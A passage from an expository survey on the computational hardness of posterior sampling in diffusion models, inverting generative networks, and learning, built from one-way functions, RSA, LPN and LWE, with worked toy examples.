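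Kwisthout and colleagues also proved a converse. They turned constraint puzzles into networks of nearly the same treewidth, and concluded that if the ETH holds, no algorithm can perform inference on arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time. Since the ETH is false, their argument no longer proves this conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true, as Computational Complexity points out about consequences of the ETH in general. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) shows without the ETH that inference stays hard even on the most favourable graphs of high treewidth. That result assumes a hypothesis about the structure of graphs, and also that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve NP-complete problems, which is still a standard belief.

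### Diffusion models and noisy measurements

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. A neural network learns the score at each noise level σ from images with added Gaussian noise. The score is the gradient of log p_σ(x), where p_σ is the density of the noisy images, so it points in the direction in which that density rises fastest. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and follows the scores as the noise level falls.

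Often the user has some information about an image, such as a blurred photograph or an incomplete MRI scan. The usual model is y = Ax + noise, where x is the true image, A is a known matrix with m rows, and y is the list of m measurements. The user wants a sample from the posterior p(x | y), which is a realistic image consistent with y.

*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) considers distributions whose scores a polynomial-size neural network can approximate closely at every noise level. Generating samples from any such distribution without a measurement takes polynomial time. The paper proves that, if one-way functions exist, some of these distributions have posteriors that every algorithm needs superpolynomial time to sample. This holds even if the sampler may fail on 10% of measurements and, on the rest, only has to land within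 distance 1/10 of a true posterior sample 90% of the time. Unlike Cooper's theorem, which concerns the worst network and observation, this result shows that a typical measurement from a fixed model is hard, because one-way functions are hard to invert on random inputs.

The proof builds a one-way function f into the data. In the simplest version, each "image" is a pair (s, f(s)), where s is a random string of +1s and −1s. Such pairs are easy to generate, but if we measure only f(s), sampling from the posterior requires inverting f.

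This version has a gap, because many of the pairs blur together at intermediate noise levels, and perhaps no small network can compute the scores there. The difficulty would then lie in building the diffusion model, so the example would not show that inference is hard. Gupta and colleagues closed the gap by encoding f(s) in the position of a fine grid. A coordinate that stands for +1 takes values at multiples of a small spacing ε, and one that stands for −1 takes values halfway between them. In both cases the values follow a bell curve. With ε = 0.1, for example, 0.30 means +1 and 0.35 means −1.

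Noise much larger than ε blurs both grids into the same bell curve, which removes all trace of f(s) and makes the scores simple. At lower noise levels, the coordinates that encode s are still far enough apart to read, so the network can recover s, compute f(s), and use it to compute the score. The two ranges of noise overlap, so a polynomial-size network can compute the score at every noise level.

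To find an input that f maps to a given string, we write the string in the grid code, add measurement noise much smaller than ε, and pass the result to the posterior sampler. Rounding the coordinates for s to the nearest signs then gives a correct input at least a quarter of the time. No efficient algorithm could succeed that often if f were one-way.

Rejection sampling does sample the posterior, though slowly, provided the measurement noise is larger than the diffusion model's own errors. It generates images without using y, keeps each image x with probability exp(−‖Ax − y‖²/2β²), where β is the size of the measurement noise, and stops at the first image it keeps. The number of attempts for m measurements grows roughly as (1/β)^m, so 20 measurements with β = 0.1 could take around 10^20 images.

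Gupta and colleagues showed that rejection sampling is close to optimal in general if some one-way function on m bits takes time 2^Ω(m) to invert. Under that assumption, sampling the posterior in their construction takes time at least 2^Ω(m), while rejection sampling takes 2^O(m log log d) times a polynomial in d, the number of coordinates in the image. The new 3SAT algorithms refute the assumption for functions with linear-size circuits, but not for all functions.

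### Running a ReLU generator backward

Other image generators compute a single function G from a short code z to an image, and inverting G means finding a code that produces a given image. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) proves that deciding whether such a code exists is NP-complete for two-layer ReLU networks if each entry of the code is +1 or −1, and for four-layer networks if the entries are real numbers.

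A 3SAT formula translates easily into such a network. If true is +1 and false is −1, then max(0, −a − b − c − 2) is 1 when the clause "a or b or c" fails and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up one such ReLU per clause outputs the number of failed clauses, so finding a code with output 0 solves the formula. For real-valued codes, *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) describes a network that also clips each of the n entries to the range from −1 to 1 and adds up their absolute values. This sum is n only if every clipped entry is +1 or −1. The paper also derives an exponential lower bound from a strengthened form of ETH that has since been refuted, but the NP-completeness proof doesn't depend on that assumption.

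Inverting one ReLU layer is easy because the inputs that give a particular output form a convex set, and linear programming finds one of them. With several layers, the hard part is working out which hidden ReLUs were active, because after that only a system of linear equations remains.

If the weights are random and each layer is wider than the previous one by a large enough constant factor, inversion takes polynomial time with high probability. About half the ReLUs in each layer are then active, and each active ReLU gives one exact equation for the layer's input. A wide layer gives enough equations to determine its input, so an algorithm can work back from the image one layer at a time. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) gives layer-by-layer algorithms that instead rely on most hidden-layer values being zero. Trained weights aren't random, so the guarantee for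 random weights applies to real generators only to the extent that they behave like random ones.

### What practical samplers compute

The diffusion methods people use every day to restore images often give good-looking results, but they don't contradict the theorem by Gupta and colleagues because they only approximate the posterior. To sample it exactly, a diffusion model would need to add a guidance term to its score, the gradient of log p(y | xₜ), where xₜ is the current noisy image. Computing that term requires averaging over every clean image that could have produced xₜ. *Bridging Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* (2025), a survey, identifies this integral as the main computational bottleneck.

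DPS, a popular method, replaces the possible clean images with their average, which can cause large errors. If a clean pixel is equally likely to be −1 or 1, the average is 0, and DPS treats a reading of 0 as very likely even though neither value would produce it. At each step, replacement methods overwrite the observed part of the image with a noisy copy of the measurement, which also only approximates the posterior. Particle methods run many samples in parallel and favour those that match y. They converge to the true posterior as the number of samples goes to infinity, but the theorem implies that a polynomial number isn't always enough.

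Good benchmark scores are weak evidence that a sampler has found the posterior. In *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that their sampler converges to the posterior if the diffusion model is exact and the number of steps goes to infinity, but they did not bound how many steps a given accuracy takes. In their experiments, the sampler used 100 network evaluations and matched or beat earlier methods on many measures. However, they got the best results by setting one of its randomness parameters to 0, while the convergence theorems require that parameter to be 1 or to grow without limit.

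An output can also score well without being a posterior sample. When Jiao and colleagues enlarged low-resolution faces, averaging four outputs raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of closeness to the original, from 29.84 to 30.35, but worsened the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall distribution of outputs with that of real images, from 34.16 to 40.62 (lower is better). An average of several plausible faces can be closer to the original than any one of them, yet look less like a real face.

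### When posterior sampling is provably efficient

Guidance methods often aim for a more general target, the model's density multiplied by e^r(x) for some reward r. Posterior sampling is the case where r(x) = log p(y | x). If r is linear, r(x) = b·x, the problem is easy given exact scores, because the new score at noise level σ is b plus the old score at the shifted point x + σ²b. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026) extends this to quadratic rewards that are positive and depend on only a few directions. For a single direction a, e^((a·x)²/2) is the average of e^(g a·x) over a standard normal g, which turns the problem into a mixture of linear ones.

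The same work proves that a negative quadratic reward is intractable even in one direction. For example, let a be a list of whole numbers and x a random string of signs (±1). If the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, the reward −λ(a·x)² makes almost every sample such a split when λ is large enough. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-complete.

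Observing very precisely that a·x is 0 creates the same problem, so even one measurement can make inference hard. The measurement must be precise because partition is hard only when the numbers have many digits. With one measurement and moderate noise, rejection sampling is fast.

*Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (Xun, Gupta and Price, 2025) gives an algorithm that takes polynomial time if the density of images is strongly log-concave (roughly, it has a single peak and falls off at least as fast as a bell curve) and the learned scores are accurate enough. The algorithm first generates an image without using the measurement y. It then adds a lot of artificial noise to y and removes it in stages. At each stage, it moves the image towards the new posterior by taking small steps along the score and adding random jitter. Because the posterior changes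 only gradually, the algorithm doesn't need scores for images unlike the training images.

The distribution of real images doesn't have a single peak, so Xun and colleagues also proved a local version. This version assumes that a simpler method already gives a rough reconstruction, and that the density is log-concave in a large enough region around the true image. Under these assumptions, if any algorithm, however slow, could recover the image to within distance r, theirs recovers it to within 2r in polynomial time, with a slightly higher chance of failure. In MRI, older reconstruction methods could supply the rough image.

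*Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) also starts from a rough solution but achieves a weaker form of accuracy. Its samples come close to the posterior for a slightly noisy version of the prior. They also come close to the true posterior in Fisher information, which compares the slopes of the two log densities. Two distributions can have nearly the same slopes but very different shares of their samples in widely separated clusters.

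Finding a rough solution is also hard in the construction based on one-way functions. Xun and colleagues consider a simplified version in which the data lie near points (s, f(s)) whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. If an estimate is within distance 1/3 of the right point, each of its coordinates is within 1/3 of the correct bit, so rounding the estimate gives s. Finding a rough solution for these data is therefore as hard as inverting f.

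## From one-way functions to functions no efficient learner can predict

A one-way function makes it hard to recover a whole input, which is enough to make posterior sampling hard. Prediction is a smaller task because each label is a single bit. To show that some rules can't be learned efficiently, even by an improper learner, cryptographers turn a one-way function into a function whose output on every new input looks random. They do this in stages, proving at each stage that breaking the new object would break the previous one.

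### Hiding a single bit

A one-way function can still reveal much of its input. If g is one-way, then so is the function that applies g to the first half of x and copies the second half unchanged. A hard-core bit of f is a bit B(x) that is easy to compute from x, but that no efficient algorithm can predict from f(x) with probability above 1/2 + negl(n).

Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that a small change gives any one-way function f a hard-core bit. The modified function takes x and a random string r of the same length, and outputs f(x) and r. The hard-core bit is the parity of the bits of x at the positions where r has a 1. If x = 1011 and r = 0110, those are the second and third positions, which hold 0 and 1, so the bit is 1.

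The proof turns a predictor of this parity into an inverter. If the predictor is always right, querying it on r = 1000 gives the first bit of x, 0100 gives the second, and so on. If it is right for only 90% of strings r, it may be wrong on exactly these strings. So the inverter picks a random r, queries the predictor on r and on r with its first bit flipped, and checks whether the two answers differ. Both answers are right for at least 80% of choices of r, and in those cases they differ exactly when the first bit of x is 1. A majority vote over many random r gives this bit with high probability.

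If the predictor is right only 51% of the time, pairs of its answers are too unreliable, so the inverter guesses one answer in each pair itself. It picks 20 random strings and guesses their 20 parities. Together, the 20 guesses also fix the parity of every combination of the strings, about a million in all. The inverter now needs the predictor for only the other answer in each pair, and 51% accuracy is enough for the vote. There are only about a million ways to guess the 20 parities, so the inverter tries them all and checks each resulting candidate x by computing f(x).

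### Stretching a short seed

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from random. The simplest construction starts from a one-way permutation f, which maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. The generator outputs f(x) followed by B(x), so n bits become n + 1. (The string r is also part of the seed, and the generator copies it to the output.)

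The first n bits are uniformly random, because f only rearranges the n-bit strings. Any test that distinguishes the generator's output from random bits must therefore use the last bit, and we can use such a test to predict B(x) from f(x). We append a random bit c to f(x) and run the test. If the test classifies the result as generator output, we guess that B(x) is c, and otherwise we guess the opposite.

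To get more bits, we set the last bit aside as output, apply the generator to the other n bits, and repeat. MIT uses a hybrid argument to prove that this is safe. The argument compares a chain of distributions, where the i-th has i bits from the generator followed by coin flips. Suppose a test tells 1,000 generated bits from 1,000 coin flips with an advantage of 0.1. The chain has 1,000 steps, so the test must tell at least one pair of neighbours apart with an advantage of at least 0.0001. Those neighbours differ only in whether one bit is generated or a coin flip, so we can use the test to predict that generated bit from the earlier bits with probability at least 0.5001. A non-negligible advantage remains non-negligible after division by a polynomial, so this contradicts the security of the generator.

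Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby used a more complicated construction to show that any one-way function yields a secure generator. Each stage lengthens the keys by a polynomial factor and weakens the guarantee, so the theorem does not provide a practical way to build one.

### A tree of pseudorandom strings

A generator of this kind produces its bits in order, so reaching the 2^100th bit would mean computing all the earlier ones. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, found a way to jump straight to any position in an exponentially long list. The result is a pseudorandom function, and as Bogdanov and Rosen note in *Pseudorandom Functions*, the construction works with any generator G that doubles the length of its seed. Call the left half of its output G₀(s) and the right half G₁(s). The key s sits at the root of a binary tree,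 and each input bit chooses a half. For a 3-bit input,

f_s(x₁x₂x₃) = G_x₃(G_x₂(G_x₁(s)))

A toy generator on 2-bit seeds shows how this works, though it is far too small to be secure. Let G map 00 to 0010, 01 to 1100, 10 to 0111 and 11 to 1001. With the key 10, the first application gives 0111, so the root's children are 01 and 11. The whole tree is:

| Depth | Strings from left to right |
|---|---|
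| 0 (the key) | 10 |
| 1 | 01, 11 |
| 2 | 11, 00, 10, 01 |
| 3 (inputs 000 to 111) | 10, 01, 00, 10, 01, 11, 11, 00 |

For the input 011, we go left to 01, right to 00 and right again to 10, so f_s(011) = 10. To get one-bit labels, we can keep the last bit of each string, which gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. For 128-bit inputs the tree has 2^128 leaves, but computing any one of them takes only 128 applications of G.

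The security proof is another hybrid argument, by depth. The first version is the real tree. The second has truly random strings at depth 1, with everything below them computed by G. The third does the same at depth 2, and the fourth has random strings at depth 3, which makes it a truly random function. An algorithm that distinguishes the first version from the last must distinguish some pair of neighbouring versions with at least a third of its advantage. Neighbouring versions differ only in whether the pairs of strings at one depth are outputs of G on random seeds or truly random, so this algorithm would break G. A deep tree has too many nodes to fill in, but an efficient algorithm queries only polynomially many inputs, so random strings can be chosen as the queries reach them.

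### A learner would be a distinguisher

Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn the class of all f_s with one-bit labels. It receives random labelled examples and can also obtain the label of any input it chooses (a membership query). It outputs a predictor of any form with an error of at most 10%.

We can use this learner to test an unknown function F, which is either f_s with a random key s or a truly random function. We run the learner, answer its requests by evaluating F, and then try its predictor on 100 fresh random inputs. If F is f_s, the predictor gets about 90 or more right. If F is truly random, the labels of the new inputs are independent of the learner's data, so any predictor gets about 50 right. A threshold of 70 almost always separates the two cases. No efficient algorithm can tell f_s from a random function, so the learner cannot exist.

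The argument treats the predictor as a black box, so it applies to decision trees, neural networks and any other predictor that is quick to evaluate. It also covers learners that are only slightly better than guessing, because testing more inputs can reveal a smaller advantage. According to Servedio, Valiant had already pointed out the connection in 1984. If one-way functions exist, then, no efficient algorithm can learn the class of polynomial-size circuits, even from uniformly random inputs and with membership queries.

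Reductions from NP-complete problems show that a learner fails on at least one target. This proof gives the stronger result that a target defined by a randomly chosen key is hard. Blanc and colleagues point out that a PAC hardness result doesn't require random targets to be hard, and that theorists have long asked whether a weaker assumption would be enough to prove one.

By the same argument, cryptographers cannot find pseudorandom functions in a class that has an efficient learner. MIT gives linear threshold functions as an example of such a class. Small DNFs are another, because Jeffrey Jackson's 1997 algorithm learns them over uniformly random inputs using membership queries.

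### Learning to decrypt

In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant took a second approach, treating an eavesdropper on public-key encryption as a learner. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of a secret, the trapdoor, can decrypt it efficiently.

In the RSA system, for example, the public key might consist of N = 8633 and the exponent 5. To encrypt a number, we raise it to the fifth power and take the remainder after division by N, so 7 becomes 8174. The owner knows that N = 97 × 89 and can therefore work out the decrypting exponent, 5069. This exponent reverses the encryption because 5 × 5069 is one more than a multiple of 96 × 88.

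An eavesdropper doesn't know 5069 but can encrypt any number. Encrypting 7, 9 and 10 gives 8174, 7251 and 5037. Each encrypted number, paired with its original, is a labelled example of decryption. If the label is the last bit of the message, the examples are (8174, 1), (7251, 1) and (5037, 0). The eavesdropper can make as many examples as a learner needs, with exactly the same distribution as real encrypted messages.

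Werner Alexi and colleagues proved in 1988 that anyone who can predict the last bit of a message from its RSA encryption noticeably better than chance can recover the whole message, so the last bit is hard-core for RSA. The eavesdropper could therefore use an efficient learner for this rule to decrypt new messages completely, which would break RSA.

Unlike predicting a table of coin flips, this learning problem is fair, because the short, fast rule "raise to the power 5069 and take the last bit" labels every example correctly. The learner fails because it cannot find the rule, even though its predictor could be large enough to represent it.

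### Training on self-made pairs

The eavesdropper's method looks like a general way to invert functions. The learner picks many random inputs x, computes f(x) for each, and trains a model on the pairs (f(x), x) until it maps outputs back to inputs. The learner can generate as much perfectly labelled training data as time allows.

If f is one-way, the recipe fails. Generating the pairs takes polynomial time, and so does any feasible training run. The whole procedure, including applying the trained model to a new output, is therefore one of the efficient algorithms A in the definition of a one-way function, so its chance of success is negligible. This holds for any model architecture and any efficient way of choosing the training inputs. Kearns and Valiant prove a matching theorem for trapdoor functions. If rules from some class can compute each bit of the message given the trapdoor, no efficient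 algorithm can learn that class.

This argument holds only when N is large. With N = 8633, an eavesdropper can encrypt all 8,633 possible messages and look up the answers, but for a 2,048-bit N the table would be too large to store. A model may also learn whatever f leaks. If f copies half of x to its output, a trained model will get that half right, and its average accuracy per bit will be about 75% even if it has learned nothing about the rest. Finally, the argument applies only to one-way functions, so it doesn't rule out learning in the many scientific inverse problems where training on simulated pairs helps.

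### Which classes the results reach

Decrypting with RSA means computing a large power, and the usual method, repeated squaring, seems to need a deep circuit. Kearns and Valiant wanted to show that much simpler rules are also hard to learn, so they added the repeated squares to the input. Each example contains the encrypted message y followed by y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all reduced modulo N. Since the exponent 5069 = 4096 + 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 8 + 4 + 1, decryption now only requires multiplying eight numbers from the list modulo N. The longer input doesn't help the eavesdropper, who could have computed the same powers from y.

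A circuit of logarithmic depth is enough to multiply numbers from a list, and so is a Boolean formula of polynomial size. Further reductions extend the result to threshold circuits of constant depth, which resemble neural networks with a fixed number of layers, and to finite automata, which read the input one bit at a time and remember only their current state.

| Hard class | Sufficient assumption | Hard with membership queries? |
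|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-size circuits | One-way functions exist | Yes |
| Threshold circuits of depth 5 | Factoring Blum integers is hard | Yes |
| Boolean formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits | Inverting RSA, factoring Blum integers or recognizing quadratic residues is hard | Yes, if factoring Blum integers is hard |
| Finite automata | The same as for formulas | No |

A Blum integer is a product of two primes that both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and a quadratic residue modulo N is the remainder of a perfect square when divided by N. The result for depth 5 comes from Moni Naor and Omer Reingold, who built pseudorandom functions from such circuits. It holds even for uniformly random inputs, and it extends to Boolean formulas because polynomial-size formulas can compute anything these circuits can.

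Dana Angluin's algorithm learns finite automata efficiently with membership queries, while Kearns and Valiant's theorem rules out learning them efficiently from random examples alone. A membership query about a decryption rule amounts to asking the key's owner to decrypt a message the learner chooses, and basic RSA is not guaranteed to be secure against such requests. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov extended several of the hardness results to learners with queries by starting from encryption systems designed to withstand these requests.

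All the entries in the table rest on unproved assumptions. The 3SAT algorithms known as of October 2026 take more than polynomial time, so they don't contradict the existence of one-way functions. Shor's algorithm would refute all three number-theoretic assumptions on a large quantum computer, although no published algorithm for ordinary computers does. Other proofs rely on the hardness of lattice problems, which Shor's algorithm does not solve.

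Overparameterization is a good answer to the NP-hardness proofs, but it doesn't help here. Kearns and Valiant proved that it is hard to find any efficient rule that fits the data and is much smaller than the data, even if the rule may be far larger than the smallest one that fits. Their theorem covers rules of size up to k^α|S|^β, where k is the size of the smallest rule that fits, |S| is the number of bits in the data, α is any constant and β is any constant below 1. The network with one ReLU per example is too large for the theorem to cover.

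However, the hard examples are encrypted messages, which are as contrived as the training sets in the NP-hardness proofs. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that such a lower bound is only as strong as its assumption and the distribution that the encryption scheme generates.

### When the order of examples matters

The same tree also separates two models of learning. In the mistake-bound model, an adversary chooses the examples and their order. The learner must predict each label before seeing it and may make only polynomially many mistakes overall. Any efficient learner for this model can be turned into an efficient PAC learner. With unlimited time, the reverse also holds for bit-string inputs. A learner can predict by majority vote among all the rules that fit the labels seen so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so the learner makes at most 128 mistakes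 on a class of 2^128 rules.

Blum proved in *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain* that the reverse fails for efficient learners if one-way functions exist. In his class, each example contains a leaf's position in the tree and enough extra strings to compute every leaf to its right, but no leaf to its left. The extra strings are those at the right child of each node where the path to the leaf turns left.

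In the toy tree, the path to 010 goes left, right, left. Its example therefore includes the string 10 at leaf 011 and the string 11 at the root's right child, from which anyone can compute leaves 100 to 111. The label is the last bit of leaf 010, which these strings don't reveal.

A PAC learner can store the leftmost example with label 1. It computes the label of anything to the right of that example and predicts 0 for anything to the left. Its only mistakes are on examples to the left that have label 1, and these are rare once the sample is large enough. For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.01, 47 examples are enough, however large the tree is.

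An adversary can defeat every efficient learner by presenting the leaves from right to left. Each new label then depends on a string that no earlier example reveals, so the learner is wrong about half the time over exponentially many examples. Membership queries don't help, because the learner would have to construct a valid example further to the left to ask about it. Blum calls the class "very non-natural" and knew of no natural class that separates the two models.

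### Robust classifiers that no efficient learner finds

An attacker can also choose inputs, and image classifiers are vulnerable to this. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a network give the wrong label. In 2018, the best defence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, was less than 50% accurate under small perturbations, while ordinary classifiers were more than 95% accurate on unaltered images. For nearly every example, a robust classifier gives the right label to the example and to every input within a given distance of it.

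Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, considered four explanations for why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. They argued against the data explanation because, if a robust classifier exists, the number of examples needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, much as in ordinary learning. They also constructed a task where computation is the obstacle, at least for algorithms that use only approximate averages over the data.

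*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended this to all efficient algorithms, assuming that recognizing quadratic residues is hard. The learner must distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from a random string. The generator has a trapdoor, so an efficient classifier exists, but no efficient learner can find it. Each input also includes a bit that gives the label, which makes the task trivial unless an attacker erases that bit.

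Their efficient classifier tolerates only a constant number of flipped bits, though they believed it could tolerate very large perturbations. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) pointed this out in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. The trapdoor lets the classifier recognize only exact outputs of the generator, so the classifier has to try every way of undoing the flips. A 1,000-bit string has about 166 million possible combinations of three flipped bits and more than 10^23 combinations of ten.

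Degwekar and colleagues repaired the construction with an error-correcting code, and needed only the assumption that one-way functions exist. Let F be a pseudorandom function with a secret key and one-bit outputs. An example of class 0 is the bit 0 followed by an encoding of x and F(x). An example of class 1 is the bit 1 followed by an encoding of x and the opposite of F(x). The task then has three properties:

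- A learner can classify unaltered examples perfectly by reading the first bit.
- Anyone with the key can classify robustly. If the code has m bits, they can correct up to m/8 errors, recover x and the bit after it, and compare that bit with F(x).
- An attacker who sets the first bit to 0 defeats every efficient learner, because classifying the rest requires predicting F.

If we replace F with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute on average, even the robust classifier has to be slow. Almost any random function has this property, so this version needs no cryptographic assumption. However, there may be no efficient way to generate the examples.

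Degwekar and colleagues doubt that natural tasks are like this, because they also proved a converse. Any task for which an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn would yield a one-way function and, under some further conditions, a weak form of public-key encryption. They would find it very surprising if classifying photographs yielded cryptography, and suggest that for natural tasks the right algorithm may not have been discovered yet. However, the converse counts a task as hard only if one efficient attack defeats every efficient learner, and image classification might be hard even if no single efficient attack does so.

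A later result supports the optimistic view for some kinds of data. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) observes that efficient algorithms can learn classes of robust functions even when no function in the class fits the data perfectly. This relies on a measure of how much boundary a function has under a Gaussian distribution, whereas the examples of Degwekar and colleagues are widely separated codewords, which are very unlike Gaussian data. The learned predictor need not be robust, however, and the paper leaves open whether some robust classes can be learned efficiently only through non-robust predictors.

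Hardness could also hinder the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) proposes a weaker definition of robustness that allows harmful perturbations to exist as long as no efficient attacker can find them.

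## Noisy equations and the hardness of learning simple models

Decrypting RSA takes arithmetic on large numbers, so hardness results based on it apply only to rules complex enough to express that arithmetic. Theorists start from simpler problems to prove hardness for simpler rules, such as short DNFs, small decision trees and shallow neural networks. Several of these problems are systems of equations that would be easy to solve if every equation were exactly right.

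### Parity with some wrong labels

Five unknown bits s₁, …, s₅ describe a parity rule on five-bit inputs, where sᵢ is 1 if the rule counts bit i. Each labelled example gives an equation modulo 2:

| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 11000 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 01100 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 00110 | 0 | s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| 00011 | 1 | s₄ + s₅ = 1 |
| 10101 | 0 | s₁ + s₃ + s₅ = 0 |

Adding all five equations cancels everything except s₃ and gives s₃ = 1. Substituting this into the original equations gives s₂ = 0, s₁ = 1, s₄ = 1 and s₅ = 0, so the secret is 10110. Gaussian elimination finds such combinations systematically.

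Suppose the second label is wrong. The same steps give 10001, which differs from the true secret in three of its five bits. The calculation doesn't reveal the mistake, because five independent equations in five unknowns always have a solution.

In learning parity with noise (LPN), each label is wrong with a fixed probability, such as 10%. The data can still determine the secret parity. With 128-bit inputs and 512 examples, for example, the true parity agrees with about 461 labels, while the chance that any other parity agrees with 410 or more is below 1 in 10,000.

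One way to find the secret is to pick 128 independent equations, solve them, and check the answer on the remaining examples. This works if all 128 labels are right, which has probability 0.9^128, or about 1.4 × 10^−6. It therefore takes about 700,000 attempts on average, which is easy for a computer. With 512-bit inputs, the probability falls to about 4 × 10^−24, and the average rises to about 3 × 10^23 attempts. This method fails only when the noise is substantial. If only one label in 1,000 were wrong, all 128 labels would be right 88% of the time.

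Adding equations compounds the noise. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of k labels is right with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2η)^k/2. At 10% noise, that is 58% for eight labels and only 50.04% for 32. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found an algorithm that keeps the number of additions small. It divides the n input bits into blocks, pairs up equations whose inputs agree on the first block, and adds each pair, which cancels that block. It repeats this for later blocks until it has many short equations and can take a majority vote. Using more blocks makes each block shorter, so matching pairs are easier to find, but the final equations are noisier. The best balance is roughly log n blocks, with which the algorithm needs 2^O(n/log n) time and about as many examples.

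This subexponential running time is shorter than exponential but far longer than polynomial. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) notes that a subexponential algorithm also exists when the errors depend on the input, because a reduction turns such errors into random ones when the inputs are uniformly random.

In *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, Bangachev (2026) studies sparse LPN, where each equation involves only k of the n unknowns. Many attacks look for a small set of equations whose left-hand sides cancel. The sum of their labels is then the sum of their errors, which is usually 0 if the set is small and the noise is low, whereas it would be 0 only half the time if the labels were coin flips. With more than about n^(k/2) equations, two of them probably have the same left-hand side, which makes the search easy. Bangachev finds that with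 fewer equations and more noise, there are large ranges where nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm exists.

The LPN assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm finds the secret when the noise rate is constant. If it holds, improper learners, which may output predictors that aren't parities, fail too, because Goldreich and Levin's method can recover a parity from any predictor that matches it noticeably better than guessing.

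### Whole numbers with small errors

Learning with errors (LWE) replaces the bits with whole numbers modulo q. Instead of a few wrong equations, nearly every equation is slightly off. With q = 101 and the secret s = (7, 20), three such equations might be

13s₁ + 5s₂ ≈ 91

40s₁ + 9s₂ ≈ 55

22s₁ + 61s₂ ≈ 62

The exact right-hand sides are 90, 56 and 61. Two unknowns are easy to find by trying all 10,201 possibilities, but with n unknowns there are q^n possibilities. Cryptographers usually work with a version of the problem where the task is only to decide whether a list of equations comes from a secret in this way or has random right-hand sides. For the usual choices of q, this is about as hard as finding the secret.

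LWE is unusual because it is provably hard on average if a certain lattice problem is hard for quantum computers in the worst case. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. In 2005, Oded Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE equations would give an efficient quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in every lattice, to within a polynomial factor. This lattice problem is not thought to be NP-hard at that accuracy, so P ≠ NP would not be enough to guarantee that LWE is hard. No one has found an efficient algorithm for LWE so far, although researchers have claimed polynomial-time quantum algorithms for related problems. *Beyond LWE* (2026) refutes one of these claims.

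### Learning to decrypt with noisy equations

Regev also built a public-key encryption system from LWE. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used this system to prove that a class much simpler than Boolean formulas is hard to learn. They followed Kearns and Valiant in treating decryption as the rule to be learned.

The public key is a list of noisy equations, such as the three above. To encrypt the bit 0, we add up a random subset of them. To encrypt 1, we do the same and then add 50, about half of 101, to the right-hand side. For example, the first and third equations add up to 35s₁ + 66s₂ ≈ 52, so an encryption of 1 is (35, 66, 1), since 52 + 50 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 101.

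The key's owner knows the secret (7, 20) and computes 35 × 7 + 66 × 20, which is 50 modulo 101. Subtracting this from 1 gives −49, or 52 modulo 101. Since 52 is near 50 rather than 0, the bit is 1. The difference of 2 between 52 and 50 is the sum of the errors in the two equations.

Suppose an efficient learner could learn this decryption rule with 90% accuracy. We could then use it to tell LWE equations from random ones, in three steps:

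1. We use the unknown list of equations as a public key and encrypt many random bits. Each encrypted bit is an example, and the bit is its label.
2. We run the learner on these examples.
3. We encrypt new random bits and test the learner's predictor on them.

If the equations come from LWE, the decryption rule labels the examples correctly as long as the total error is small enough. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, takes q = n² and errors of about √n. For large n and almost every key, the total error is below q/8 for every subset, so the predictor gets about 90% of the new bits right.

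If the right-hand sides are random, the predictor gets only about half of the bits right. The list has slightly more than (n + 1) log₂ q equations, so there are about 4^n times as many subsets as possible encrypted messages. Each encrypted message therefore comes from almost the same number of subsets whether the bit is 0 or 1, so it reveals almost nothing about the bit. The test in step 3 can thus distinguish random right-hand sides from LWE ones, which means an efficient learner would break LWE, whatever form its predictor takes.

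The decryption rule is simple enough to express with halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, like the threshold nodes in Blum and Rivest's network. For an encrypted message (u₁, u₂, w), let v = 94u₁ + 81u₂ + w. Then v has the same remainder modulo 101 as w − 7u₁ − 20u₂, so the bit is 1 when v lies in a band around 50, 151, 252 and so on. For the message above, v is 8,637, which lies in the band around 8,635.

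There are about 175 bands, and the bit is 0 when v is outside all of them. The value v is outside the band from a to b when (v − a)(v − b) is positive. This condition is a halfspace if each example also lists the products of all pairs of its inputs, so decryption checks whether the example is in an intersection of halfspaces, one for each band. Anyone can compute the products, so listing them doesn't help the learner.

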